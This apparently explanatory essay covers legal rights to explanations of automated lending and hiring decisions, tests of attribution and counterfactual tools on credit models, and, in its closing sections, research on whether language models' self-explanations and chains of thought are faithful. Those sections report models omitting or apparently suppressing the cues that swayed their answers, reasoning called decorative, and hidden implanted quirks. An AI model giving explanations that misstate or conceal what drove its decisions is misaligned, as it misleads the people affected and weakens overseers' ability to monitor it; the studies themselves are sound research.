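California's privacy regulator has also set 1 January 2027 as the date for its rules on automated decisions. A business must give notice before it uses the technology for a significant decision. If a consumer asks, the business must explain the logic well enough for her to understand how the system processed her data to produce its output, which comes close to giving her a reason. But the rules apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so a business can avoid them by having a competent person with real authority to change the outputs review each one. Applicants may benefit from that review, but they don't get the explanation.

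Australia requires the least. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by its Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies what kinds of decisions computer programs make or substantially help to make, and what kinds of personal information those programs use. The duty covers decisions that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. Organisations don't have to notify people about decisions in their own cases, and hardly anyone reads privacy policies.

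The table below shows the least informative answer a lender could probably get away with under each law, and who could discover whether it was false or incomplete.

| Law | Emptiest answer that would probably comply | Who could detect a false or incomplete answer |
|---|---|---|
| Australia's Privacy Act | A paragraph in the privacy policy | A regulator that inspects the lender's systems |
| Colorado's statute | "A model scored your application and an employee reviewed the score" | The attorney general |
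| Colorado's draft rules | The same, plus the score and "credit score and length of employment" | The applicant, for errors in her data; the attorney general, for a false reason |
| AI Act, Article 86 | On request, the model's role and "the main element was your score" | A regulator with the decision record |
| Consumer Credit Directive | On request, a short account of how the lender assessed her | The employee who reviews the case |
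| California's rules | On request, the data used, the output and a general account of the logic | A regulator with access to the model |
| GDPR, after CK's case | On request, one true but remote change that would have reversed the result | An authority or court that can have the model rerun |

None of these laws requires a lender to test its explanations on readers.

### Information for clinicians

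Deployers can explain only what their suppliers let them find out. Under Colorado's draft rules, a developer "should" include instructions, "as appropriate", for working out the main factors behind an output. US health officials had already issued a firmer rule, around the start of 2024. It required vendors of certified health record software to give users 31 items of information about each predictive tool they supplied, such as its training data, known risks and test results. The requirement took effect in 2025, and that December the health department proposed removing it as part of a deregulation package.

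These items described the tool in general, so a doctor could have read all 31 without learning why the software had flagged a particular patient. They were more useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy or switch on a tool, because the hospital could test the vendor's figures against data from its own patients.

### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144, which New York City put into effect in July 2023, has produced the fullest evidence of how organisations respond to a duty of this kind. It covers automated tools that screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. Employers must hire an independent auditor every year to compare the tool's results by sex, race and ethnicity, and must publish a summary of the audit. They must also tell candidates that they use the tool and which characteristics it assesses, but the law does not require them to tell rejected candidates why they were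 rejected.

The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the output and an interview equal weight therefore seems not to be covered, though Colorado's draft rules list the same practice as an example of something to disclose. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them.

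*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that in late 2023, during the law's first months, 155 Cornell University students searched 391 employers' websites for the documents as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found that 18 employers had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice.

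About 95% of the 267 employers had no report, but the study explains why nobody can tell how many of them broke the law. An employer without a report may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, may still be looking for an auditor, or may be hiding a bad result. The study calls this uncertainty null compliance. The 14 reports would mean a compliance rate of about half if a tenth of the employers used covered tools, but about 9% if six in ten did.

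Of the 26 employers that replied to a survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer posted an audit report with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not covered.

The students probably missed some notices, because they did not submit applications and some employers may send notices only to applicants. The sample also leaned towards professional jobs, and the law was new. But 16 months after it took effect, Gerchick et al. (2025) found only 44 public audit reports in a city with a vast number of employers.

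The published results look suspiciously good. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most favoured group. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports that the students found were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many, if not most, tools on the market fail this test. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report that showed two groups below 0.8.

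An employer can rationally choose not to publish a bad report. The city can fine the employer up to $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year, but a published ratio of 0.7 could become evidence in a much larger discrimination case. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer gains little from publishing beyond avoiding the fine.

*Null Compliance* found that none of the published reports explained enough to help a job seeker decide whether to apply. Students searching for the reports clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average, and only 31% of the documents they took for audit reports were audit reports. The city's rules allow employers to leave out ratios for groups that are too small, and employers left out a fifth of the ratios for this reason, mostly those for indigenous groups.

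The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by waiting for complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review calling the department's first two years of enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that when the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm advises employers on the audits the law requires, write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

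In the most telling part of the review, the Comptroller's staff independently rechecked 32 companies whose published audits the department had already examined. The department had found one problem. The staff found at least 17 potential violations, some involving doubts about the auditors' independence and their data. One company can account for several of these, and the department has not confirmed them, but the gap is too wide for borderline cases to explain. The department had also not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

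All 32 companies had published something. The department took their names from lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, so the exercise could not identify employers that had posted nothing.

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult technical experts and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. *Null Compliance* describes the law as giving the department no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller concluded that the department has this power and rarely uses it. The department declined to create a process for finding violators nobody has complained about, or to look into why it receives so few complaints. One likely reason for the low number is that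 applicants who never receive a notice don't know they have anything to complain about.

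## Reasons calculated from a model after its decision

If a lender wants to tell a refused applicant the real reason, but its model is too complicated for the subtractions that work on a scorecard, it needs a post-hoc explanation, which is calculated after the decision. One method, feature attribution, divides the prediction among the inputs. Another, counterfactual explanation, looks for a small change to the application that would have reversed the decision.

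### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

The usual way to divide a prediction comes from game theory. In the early 1950s the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to share a team's winnings according to what each player contributed. In a credit model the inputs are the players, and the amount to share is the gap between the applicant's predicted risk and some baseline, such as the average applicant's. The method starts from the baseline and switches the inputs to the applicant's own values one at a time, recording how far the predicted risk moves at each step. Because the size of a step can depend on the order, the method averages over every possible order. The average for input i is its Shapley value:

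φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. The term v(S) is the predicted risk when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values, so the second bracket is the change in predicted risk when input i also takes the applicant's value.

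On a scorecard, Shapley values give the same result as subtraction. For the applicant who scored 45 points, the shortfalls are 10, 8 and 7 points by either method when the baseline is the average applicant. Her main reason can change with the baseline under both methods.

With 652 inputs, each input has 2⁶⁵¹ sets of other inputs to work through, so software has to approximate. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) counted 193 million downloads of SHAP, the standard package, by February 2024, against 1.5 million for a leading counterfactual package. LIME, a rival attribution method, runs the model on imaginary applicants similar to the real one, fits a simple linear formula to the results, and takes the reasons from that formula.

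### Finding a change that would reverse the decision

A counterfactual explanation might read "with $400 more a month, we would have lent you $20,000". A program finds one by searching for an imaginary applicant x′ who is as close as possible to the real applicant x but whom the model would approve. The program only has to run the model, and most people can understand the result without training.

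It is hard to decide what counts as close. The woman with the lodger might have got a loan if she had earned $400 more a month, or if she had asked for $15,000 on her present income. Whoever sets up the program decides how it weighs income against loan size, and so whether $400 a month is a smaller change than $5,000 off the loan. Some changes are also impossible. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, gives the example of an applicant aged 55 who learns that the bank would have approved her at 50. She cannot make that change, though she could use the information to allege discrimination.

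Attribution and counterfactuals can also lead to different advice. Suppose an applicant with late payments and a high card balance applies to two banks, both of which refuse anyone with a risk score of 4 or more. Bank A's model adds 5 points for late payments and 5 for a high balance. Bank B's model adds 10 points if an applicant has both problems and none if she has only one.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
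|---|---|---|
| Score with both problems | 10, refused | 10, refused |
| Score with late payments only | 5, refused | 0, approved |
| Score with a high balance only | 5, refused | 0, approved |
| Shapley value of late payments | 5 | 5 |
| Shapley value of the high balance | 5 | 5 |
| Smallest change that wins approval | Fix both | Fix either |

The Shapley calculation for Bank B starts with an applicant who has neither problem, then introduces the late payments and the high balance in each possible order. Whichever problem comes first adds 0, and the other adds 10. Each problem therefore averages 5, as it does at Bank A, where it adds 5 in either order.

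Both banks could send her the same letter, naming two equally important reasons, and both letters would be accurate. If she then paid off her card, Bank B would approve her but Bank A would refuse her again. She could not learn this from the Shapley values. She could learn it from a counterfactual, although Bank B could still choose an unhelpful one. It could truthfully say that it would have approved her without the late payments, which may stay on her file for years, and leave out that paying off the card would also get her approved.

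### Testing the tools without a known true explanation

In a real model with hundreds of inputs, nobody has a list of true reasons to compare with a tool's output. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) tested the tools without such a list. The researchers, from the non-profit research centre FinRegLab and Stanford's business school, used credit bureau records on about 650,000 card applicants to build four models that predict default. Two were fairly simple, a logistic regression and a small neural network with 44 inputs each. The other two, a large set of decision trees and a bigger neural network, used all 652 inputs.

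Blattner and colleagues then drew 3,000 applicants whose predicted chance of default was above 10%, and treated them as refused. For each refusal, five vendors' tools and four open-source versions each listed four inputs as the drivers of the decision. The researchers checked these lists in two ways.

The first check looks for another applicant who closely matches the refused one on the four named inputs. If those inputs really explain the refusal, the model should usually refuse the match as well. The second check improves the four inputs, for instance by lowering a balance, and measures how far the predicted risk falls. For comparison, the researchers repeated both checks with four inputs chosen at random. On the two larger models, the averages were:

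| How the tool chose four inputs | Matching applicants the model approved | Change in predicted default risk after improving the inputs | Refused applicants who then qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Shapley values towards default (4 tools) | 4% | down 4 points | 13% |
| LIME (3 tools) | 28% | up 1 point | 3% |
| At random | 33% | none | 2% |

On these models, LIME was barely better than chance. It did much better on the logistic regression, probably because a linear formula approximates a nearly linear model well. Open-source tools did about as well as the vendors' products, so a lender could not count on a commercial tool to be more accurate.

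How a tool ranked the inputs made a large difference. Two other tools also used Shapley values but ranked inputs only by the size of their effect, ignoring whether they raised or lowered the predicted risk. With one of these tools, the larger models approved 24% of the matching applicants. If an applicant's long, clean payment record had a large effect, such a tool can list it as a reason for refusing her, even though it lowered her predicted risk.

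Good tools often gave different reasons for the same decision. On the larger models, two of the better Shapley tools shared on average only 1.8 of their four inputs for the same applicant. Some of the differences were trivial. For example, one tool might list mortgage payments 30 days late and another those 60 days late. The overlap rose to about 2.3 out of four when Blattner and colleagues grouped the inputs by the kind of information they contained, and to 3.1 when they grouped them only by type of loan. A lender can therefore make its reasons look more consistent by stating them less specifically.

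The tools did worst when the researchers asked vendors for changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. For the logistic regression, vendors proposed an average of eight changes per person, enough for 80% of applicants to qualify. For the larger neural network, they proposed an average of 137, and only 27% of applicants would have qualified. The most successful vendor got 73% approved on that model, but it needed an average of 538 changes per person, too many to list usefully in a refusal letter. For roughly a third of applicants, the proposed changes included none of the inputs the same vendor had named as reasons for the refusal.

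Some of these applicants were far from qualifying, so no short list of changes could have helped them. The tests also did not cover the letter itself. The data provider had hidden the names of some inputs, and the researchers could not check whether lenders turn the right inputs into the right reason codes. A tool could also pass both checks at Bank A and Bank B, since the two problems did cause the refusal in each case. The applicant would still not know whether to fix one problem or both.

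A lender could avoid much of this trouble by using a simpler model, but it would lose some accuracy. Given one person who later defaulted and one who did not, the logistic regression rated the defaulter as riskier about 82% of the time, and the decision trees did so about 87% of the time. Banks refine their production models much more than these were refined, so the gap at a real bank could be different.

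Supervisors may not always need an explanation of the model either. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a summary of the same project, reports that removing or adjusting the few inputs that seemed to cause racial disparities reduced accuracy and did little to improve fairness. Automated searches found fairer alternative models with a smaller loss of accuracy, without anyone having to explain the original model first.

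### Evidence that a decision was wrong

An applicant who thinks the bank made a mistake needs different information from one who wants to qualify next year. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that popular explanation methods cannot give the first applicant what she needs. They define a wrong decision by the bank's own standards. A refusal is wrong if the applicant would repay, or if her true details meet the bank's chosen risk threshold.

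Suppose the woman learns from a counterfactual that the bank would have lent to someone exactly like her who earned $5 more a month. That looks arbitrary, and if two people this similar should get the same answer, the model is wrong about one of them. But the error might be approving the imaginary applicant, in which case the bank was right to refuse the woman. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such a conflict shows only that the model makes an error somewhere near her case. Nearly every model does, so the conflict gives the bank no reason to change its decision.

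They reach similar results for LIME and for Anchors, a method that finds short rules that are enough to determine the model's decision. If LIME shows that asking for a larger loan improved an applicant's chances, the model's estimate of risk is probably inaccurate for some similar applicant, though perhaps not for her. Their proofs do not cover Shapley values, the method lenders are most likely to use, so the conclusion is better established for counterfactuals and LIME. In a footnote, they criticise one version of Shapley values for relying heavily on predictions about imaginary people very different from the applicant.

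They then describe three kinds of evidence that should persuade a bank to reverse a decision. One is a mistake in the data, if correcting it would change the result. Another is a relevant fact that the model never considered. The woman's rental income could be either. If the bank's income figure should have included it but did not, she has found a data error. If the model counts only salaries, her rental income is new evidence, and someone at the bank will have to judge how much it matters.

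The remaining kind of evidence comes from retraining the model. Developers make many arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the training, and different choices produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Suppose a bank trains 100 such models, and 70 refuse the woman while 30 approve her. Either the 70 are wrong about her or the 30 are, so at least 30% of the models are wrong. Unless the bank has grounds to prefer the model it used, it should accept that its decision had at least a 30% chance of being wrong. If all 100 models refused her, she would learn that the arbitrary choices had not decided her case, but all of them could still be using the wrong income.

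Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, reach a similar view from philosophy. They find counterfactuals inefficient for detecting errors in data or computation, and suggest letting applicants test their own changes on the model a limited number of times. Freiesleben and colleagues make nearly the same proposal. The woman could enter her salary and rent, and if the model approved her, she would know that the bank had used different figures and could ask which ones. She would probably learn more this way than from any reason the bank chose for her, though she would have to do the investigating herself.

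Banks would object that training many models costs money, that every model would have to meet the same fairness standards, and that outsiders could learn about a proprietary model by querying it. Freiesleben and colleagues accept these drawbacks but reply that a right to contest a decision means little without such evidence. They argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to it. Courts have not settled that question, but in CK's case the CJEU suggested that a company might explain how different data would have changed the result, which lends their argument some support.

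### Whether calculated reasons can satisfy the law

State and colleagues asked legal experts to judge calculated explanations against the GDPR. They approached about 30 specialists, received nine usable questionnaires and held six interviews. Each expert played an in-house legal adviser at a bank that had used a model to refuse a loan. Each saw a chart of Shapley values for the model as a whole and two of these three explanations of the refusal: a chart of Shapley values, a table of counterfactual customers, or a pair of rules, one for the refusal and one for a different result.

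The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. Their views on compliance were mixed, and State and colleagues could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The experts tended to judge an explanation by whether it would help a customer exercise her rights, which is close to judging whether it is informative. In half of the cases they saw, the model had wrongly classed the customer as high-risk, but the experts' answers differed little between these cases and the rest. Nine experts are too few to represent the legal profession, and because no customers took part, the experts had to guess what an average customer would understand. State and colleagues also assumed that the bank was honest. A dishonest lender can make such methods produce misleading explanations, so an outside check matters even when the lender uses a respected tool.

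A validated method can arguably still meet a legal duty, especially in the United States. Regulation B requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal, based on factors they actually scored. It does not require advice on how to qualify or agreement between different lenders' methods, so two of the worst results in the FinRegLab tests do not count against compliance. The better Shapley tools found inputs that mattered to the refusal, which is the first thing the rule requires. In a circular it has since withdrawn, the CFPB told lenders to validate such methods but did not say how. The two checks by Blattner and colleagues are a practical way to do so, and the auto lenders that examiners found using unvalidated methods could have run both on their own files.

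Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) make a more cautious argument about Europe in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*. They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on properties that they think the AI Act requires or favours. SHAP scored 5 for naming only inputs that influenced the result and 5 for naming all of them, provided the software calculates exact values. LIME scored 2 on both. DiCE, the counterfactual method in the legal experts' study, scored 5 for naming only relevant inputs but 1 for stability, because similar applicants can receive quite different explanations.

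These ratings are informed opinion. ChatGPT produced the first estimates, and the researchers then revised every one after reading the literature. They say a high score can guide the choice of method but does not prove compliance. The ranking of SHAP above LIME at least agrees with what Blattner and colleagues measured.

Górski thinks that a technically accurate explanation can still fail the person who receives it. Developers created these explanation methods to find faults in their models, and a consumer who receives a list of weights seldom learns what to do about it. Górski calls the result a "regulatory fiction", because the lender has complied in form with no real effect. In earlier studies by Górski and others, even lawyers had trouble understanding such output.

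Górski proposes requiring a justification as well as an explanation, borrowing a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at a conclusion and the reasons that support it. A judge has to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, but not the brain activity that led to the ruling. Górski thinks a bank should give a refused borrower the same kind of justification. On this reading, the Consumer Credit Directive's duty to explain an assessment already includes a duty to justify it.

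The woman would certainly prefer such a letter to a chart of Shapley values, but a bank can write a persuasive justification for a decision it made on other grounds. If the model refused her because of her occupation, a well-argued paragraph about her income would be worse than a confusing chart that showed the right input. A justification therefore has to start from the inputs the model used, and the attribution methods that Górski criticises are one of the few ways to identify them.

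Górski suggests that a language model could write these letters from the case file and the output of an explanation method, with expert rules to guard against invented facts. The bank would then have to check both that the calculated reasons match the scoring model and that the letter matches the calculated reasons.

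## Whether a language model's account of itself is true

Górski's letter-writing model would work from reasons that another method had already calculated. If a bank also lets a language model make the decision, there may be no calculated reasons to put in the letter. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues note in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that methods such as LIME require too much computation to scale easily to language models with hundreds of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The model's own account may then be the only statement of reasons the bank has.

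### How a model explains itself

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word and adding it to the text. Suppose one reads the woman's loan application and writes "refuse". If a bank employee asks why, the model responds in the same way, continuing a text that now includes the application, its own answer and the question. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) describes the explanation as a separate computation, and nothing guarantees that it uses whatever drove the decision. The model could build a sensible story from the application and the word "refuse", as an outsider could. It could also give the true reason, since the same network is processing the same application. The employee would see a fluent sentence in either case.

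*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, added 36 and 59. The model relied partly on something like a memorised table, with an entry for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. That account has high plausibility, meaning that readers find it convincing, but it leaves out part of what the model did.

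A model's chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before its final answer. The software developer Armin Ronacher points out that this is ordinary generated text, which the model writes in a scratchpad. The chain of thought can influence the answer that follows, unlike an explanation that the model gives afterwards.

Users often see only a summary of the chain of thought, or none of it. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* reports that developers complained of a "massive regression" when Google hid Gemini's full reasoning, because they could no longer diagnose its errors. A forum discussion, *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, quotes Anthropic's documentation for its Claude 4 models, for which a smaller model summarised only the longest chains of thought, about 5%. A summary can omit a reason given in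 the full text, so a good test result for the full text does not apply to the summary.

### Planting a cue

As with credit models, nobody has a list of the true reasons for a language model's answers, so researchers add an influence they know about. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the answer switches to B, the cue probably caused the change. They then check whether the model's explanation or chain of thought mentions the professor.

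Turpin and colleagues ran an influential early test in 2023. As Barez and colleagues describe it, they arranged multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position. When that option was wrong, the models argued for it in detail and never mentioned its position. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

Developers now train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought, and some of these models acknowledge cues much more often. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged influential cues 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 498 academic and scientific questions with six kinds of cue. In the 10,276 runs where a cue changed the answer, the rate of acknowledgment ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's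 Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did.

Such rates depend partly on how researchers classify cases. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the influence but suppress mention of it when they answer. But a keyword search can't distinguish an admission from a passing mention, so the real gap may be smaller. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a follow-up, found that the gap varies widely between models. A refusal letter would resemble the final answer more than the chain of thought, so the lower figure is more relevant to applicants.

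Explanations that researchers ask for afterwards can be far less accurate. Eftekharizadeh added a sentence to each question saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Across three small open models, this raised the share of answers naming that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When the models had to explain their choice, three of the study's four models attributed it to the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%. Larger models may mention the expert's influence more often.

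Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that omitting a cue may make an explanation incomplete without making it false. They had three small models answer each question many times. When the cue was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 chains of thought mentioned it was nearly 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. Extra attempts hardly raised this chance when the cue was in the question's metadata or formatting.

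Even the 90% would not help a borrower much, because she gets one letter. If every attempt has the same chance p of mentioning the cue, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁶,

which reaches 90% when p is only about 13%.

A planted cue can therefore show that an explanation left out one known cause. A model that passes this test may still leave out other causes that nobody planted or checked for.

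### Altering the written reasoning

Researchers can also test a chain of thought by changing it and seeing whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer after two sentences as after ten, it had probably reached that answer early. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists other versions of the test, in which researchers insert a mistake, reword the reasoning, or replace it with meaningless filler. If the answer depends on the reasoning, a mistake or filler should often change it, but rewording should not.

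*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports a test of individual reasoning steps in 16 models. For OpenAI's o4-mini, 74% to 88% of the steps were necessary to the answer on five of the six tasks, but only 24% on the sixth, a set of medical questions. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% were necessary, and the paper calls their reasoning "decorative".

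That word may be too harsh. Bank A refuses anyone who has either late payments or a high card balance. If a language model applied that policy to an applicant with both problems, it could truthfully write a step for each. If either step were deleted, the answer would still be a refusal, so neither would count as necessary.

The test can also be too lenient. Suppose an applicant's occupation leads a model to write a paragraph about her low income, and that paragraph then leads it to refuse her. The model passes the test because its refusal depends on the written reasoning, even though that reasoning never mentions her occupation.

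Different tests often give conflicting results for the same text. Zaman and Srivastava took chains of thought that had failed the cue test and replaced each with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many of their experiments, and 60% in one. In those cases, the chain of thought had affected the answer even though it left out the cue.

Some researchers alter the model's internal activity instead of its text. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for internal patterns that were active both when a model answered directly and when it reasoned first. They treat these patterns as concepts. In five open models, switching off the shared concepts lowered the probability of the answer much more than switching off randomly chosen ones. The chains of thought did not always state the concepts that affected the answer.

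### Changing what the explanation calls decisive

If a letter gives low income as the reason for a refusal, someone with access to the model can raise the income and see whether the decision changes. This counterfactual test comes close to measuring whether an explanation is informative, since it checks what a reader would predict from the explanation.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Mayne, Kang and colleagues ran such a test on 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. They took records from seven public datasets and turned each into a short description with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Each model answered and explained its answer. The researchers then chose another record that differed in at most two features, and asked five other models to predict the original model's answer for that record. Each predictor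 guessed once without seeing the explanation and once after reading it.

Mayne and colleagues report how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

For example, if explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, they provide 9 of the missing 30 points, a gain of 30%. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 36.5%, depending on the model. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The average gain was lowest on moral dilemmas, at 6.0%, and highest on a diabetes dataset, at 42.8%.

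Some explanations made prediction worse. Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

In the income task, changes to education or occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while changes to sex, race or age did not. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the relevant factors, rather than concealing social bias. That is somewhat reassuring, but lenders use occupation, and a letter that misstates its role in a decision misinforms the applicant whatever the cause.

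The researchers also replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model from a different family. That model had given the same answer to the same question but had no access to the first model's reasoning.

| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
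| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Self-explanations were consistently better than other models' explanations, which suggests that models have some knowledge of their own decisions that other models lack. But the other models' explanations still provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of what a reader learns from a self-explanation is what another capable model could have guessed from the case and the answer.

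Researchers can also ask the model to propose the change. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), a model suggests an edit that should reverse its answer, and the researchers check whether it does. They also measure the size of the edit, which would identify answers such as "with twice your income" that are true but require a large change.

### Experiments on ordinary prompts

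Planted cues and tidy records are both artificial. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) reports counterfactual experiments based mainly on real conversations between people and chatbots. The researchers had a model answer tens of thousands of prompts, usually 30 times each. A second model, typically Claude Opus 4.6, picked out unexpected behaviour and tried to find its cause by editing the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and collecting new answers each time. A separate judging step assessed how well the experiments supported the proposed cause.

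In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing a function with two inputs named "max" and "min". For the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigating model renamed the inputs "a" and "b", only one answer in 30 was wrong, which showed that the original names had misled Gemma.

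The researchers turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurred. They labelled a claim true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed the rate by 15 or less. Claude Opus 4.8 then read each original conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true.

They also gave Opus 4.8 three interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity. One answers questions about that activity, another describes it in ordinary language, and a third breaks it down into labelled features. None improved the predictions. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, adding a tool changed the score by at most 0.012, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Results were similar for a second target model, and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

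The tools usually detected both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour it affected, but seldom connected them. Among claims where the edit changed the behaviour, the tool that writes descriptions explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6%. Such tools had worked in earlier studies of models trained to hide a quirk. An implanted quirk often shows up as something foreign to the conversation, whereas in ordinary use the cause of a behaviour is already in the prompt.

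Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B why they had behaved as they did, then showed the explanations to five predictors of varying strength. The predictors did no better than they had with the conversation alone.

Chains of thought also left out important causes. In one prompt, a user asked Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 answers, and its chain of thought gave the show's popularity as the reason. The show was first on the list, and when the investigating model moved it to the end, Qwen3-8B picked it in only 4 of 30 answers.

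In another case, the user asked for an alternative history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator. The model portrayed Wilson as seeking peace in 29 of 30 answers, and 27 of the 30 chains of thought didn't discuss how to portray him. When a fictional name replaced Wilson's, only three answers portrayed the character as seeking peace. The model's knowledge of the real Wilson had apparently overridden the request, but a reader could not have seen that from the reasoning.

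Karvonen and colleagues selected behaviour that was odd and filtered out cases without a clear cause. They also barred the predictors from editing the prompts, since anyone who can do that can run the experiment instead of predicting its result. This selection of cases probably explains much of the difference from the results of Mayne and colleagues, whose models made routine judgments about structured records. An ordinary loan decision is more like those judgments. But applicants most need an explanation when a refusal makes no sense to them, and those refusals may be more like the cases Karvonen and colleagues studied.

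### The argument that a chain of thought is not an explanation

Barez and colleagues set four conditions for treating a chain of thought as a faithful explanation. The steps must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on them, and the text must include every critical cause, though not every internal calculation. The reasoning should also be sound, but they relax this condition because a model's actual reasoning can be bad.

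They argue that current models often fail to meet these conditions. For instance, a model may calculate the longest side of a triangle as 16 and then use the correct value, 13, without noting the correction. Anyone following the written steps would get a different result, so some of the work that produced the right answer is missing from the text.

Researchers themselves often overlook the problem. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, and 217 relied on them as evidence of how a model works or of its safety. Among medical papers, 14 of 35 did. Barez and colleagues consider chains of thought useful for communication and monitoring, but they want separate evidence of faithfulness before anyone treats one as an explanation.

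METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, replies that the chain of thought should be treated as a tool. A model needs to write out its reasoning when a problem is too complicated to solve in one go, so the important steps should appear there. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tested this on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B. The researchers chose maths questions that the models could not solve and gave them clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer outright, while others required calculation. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue.

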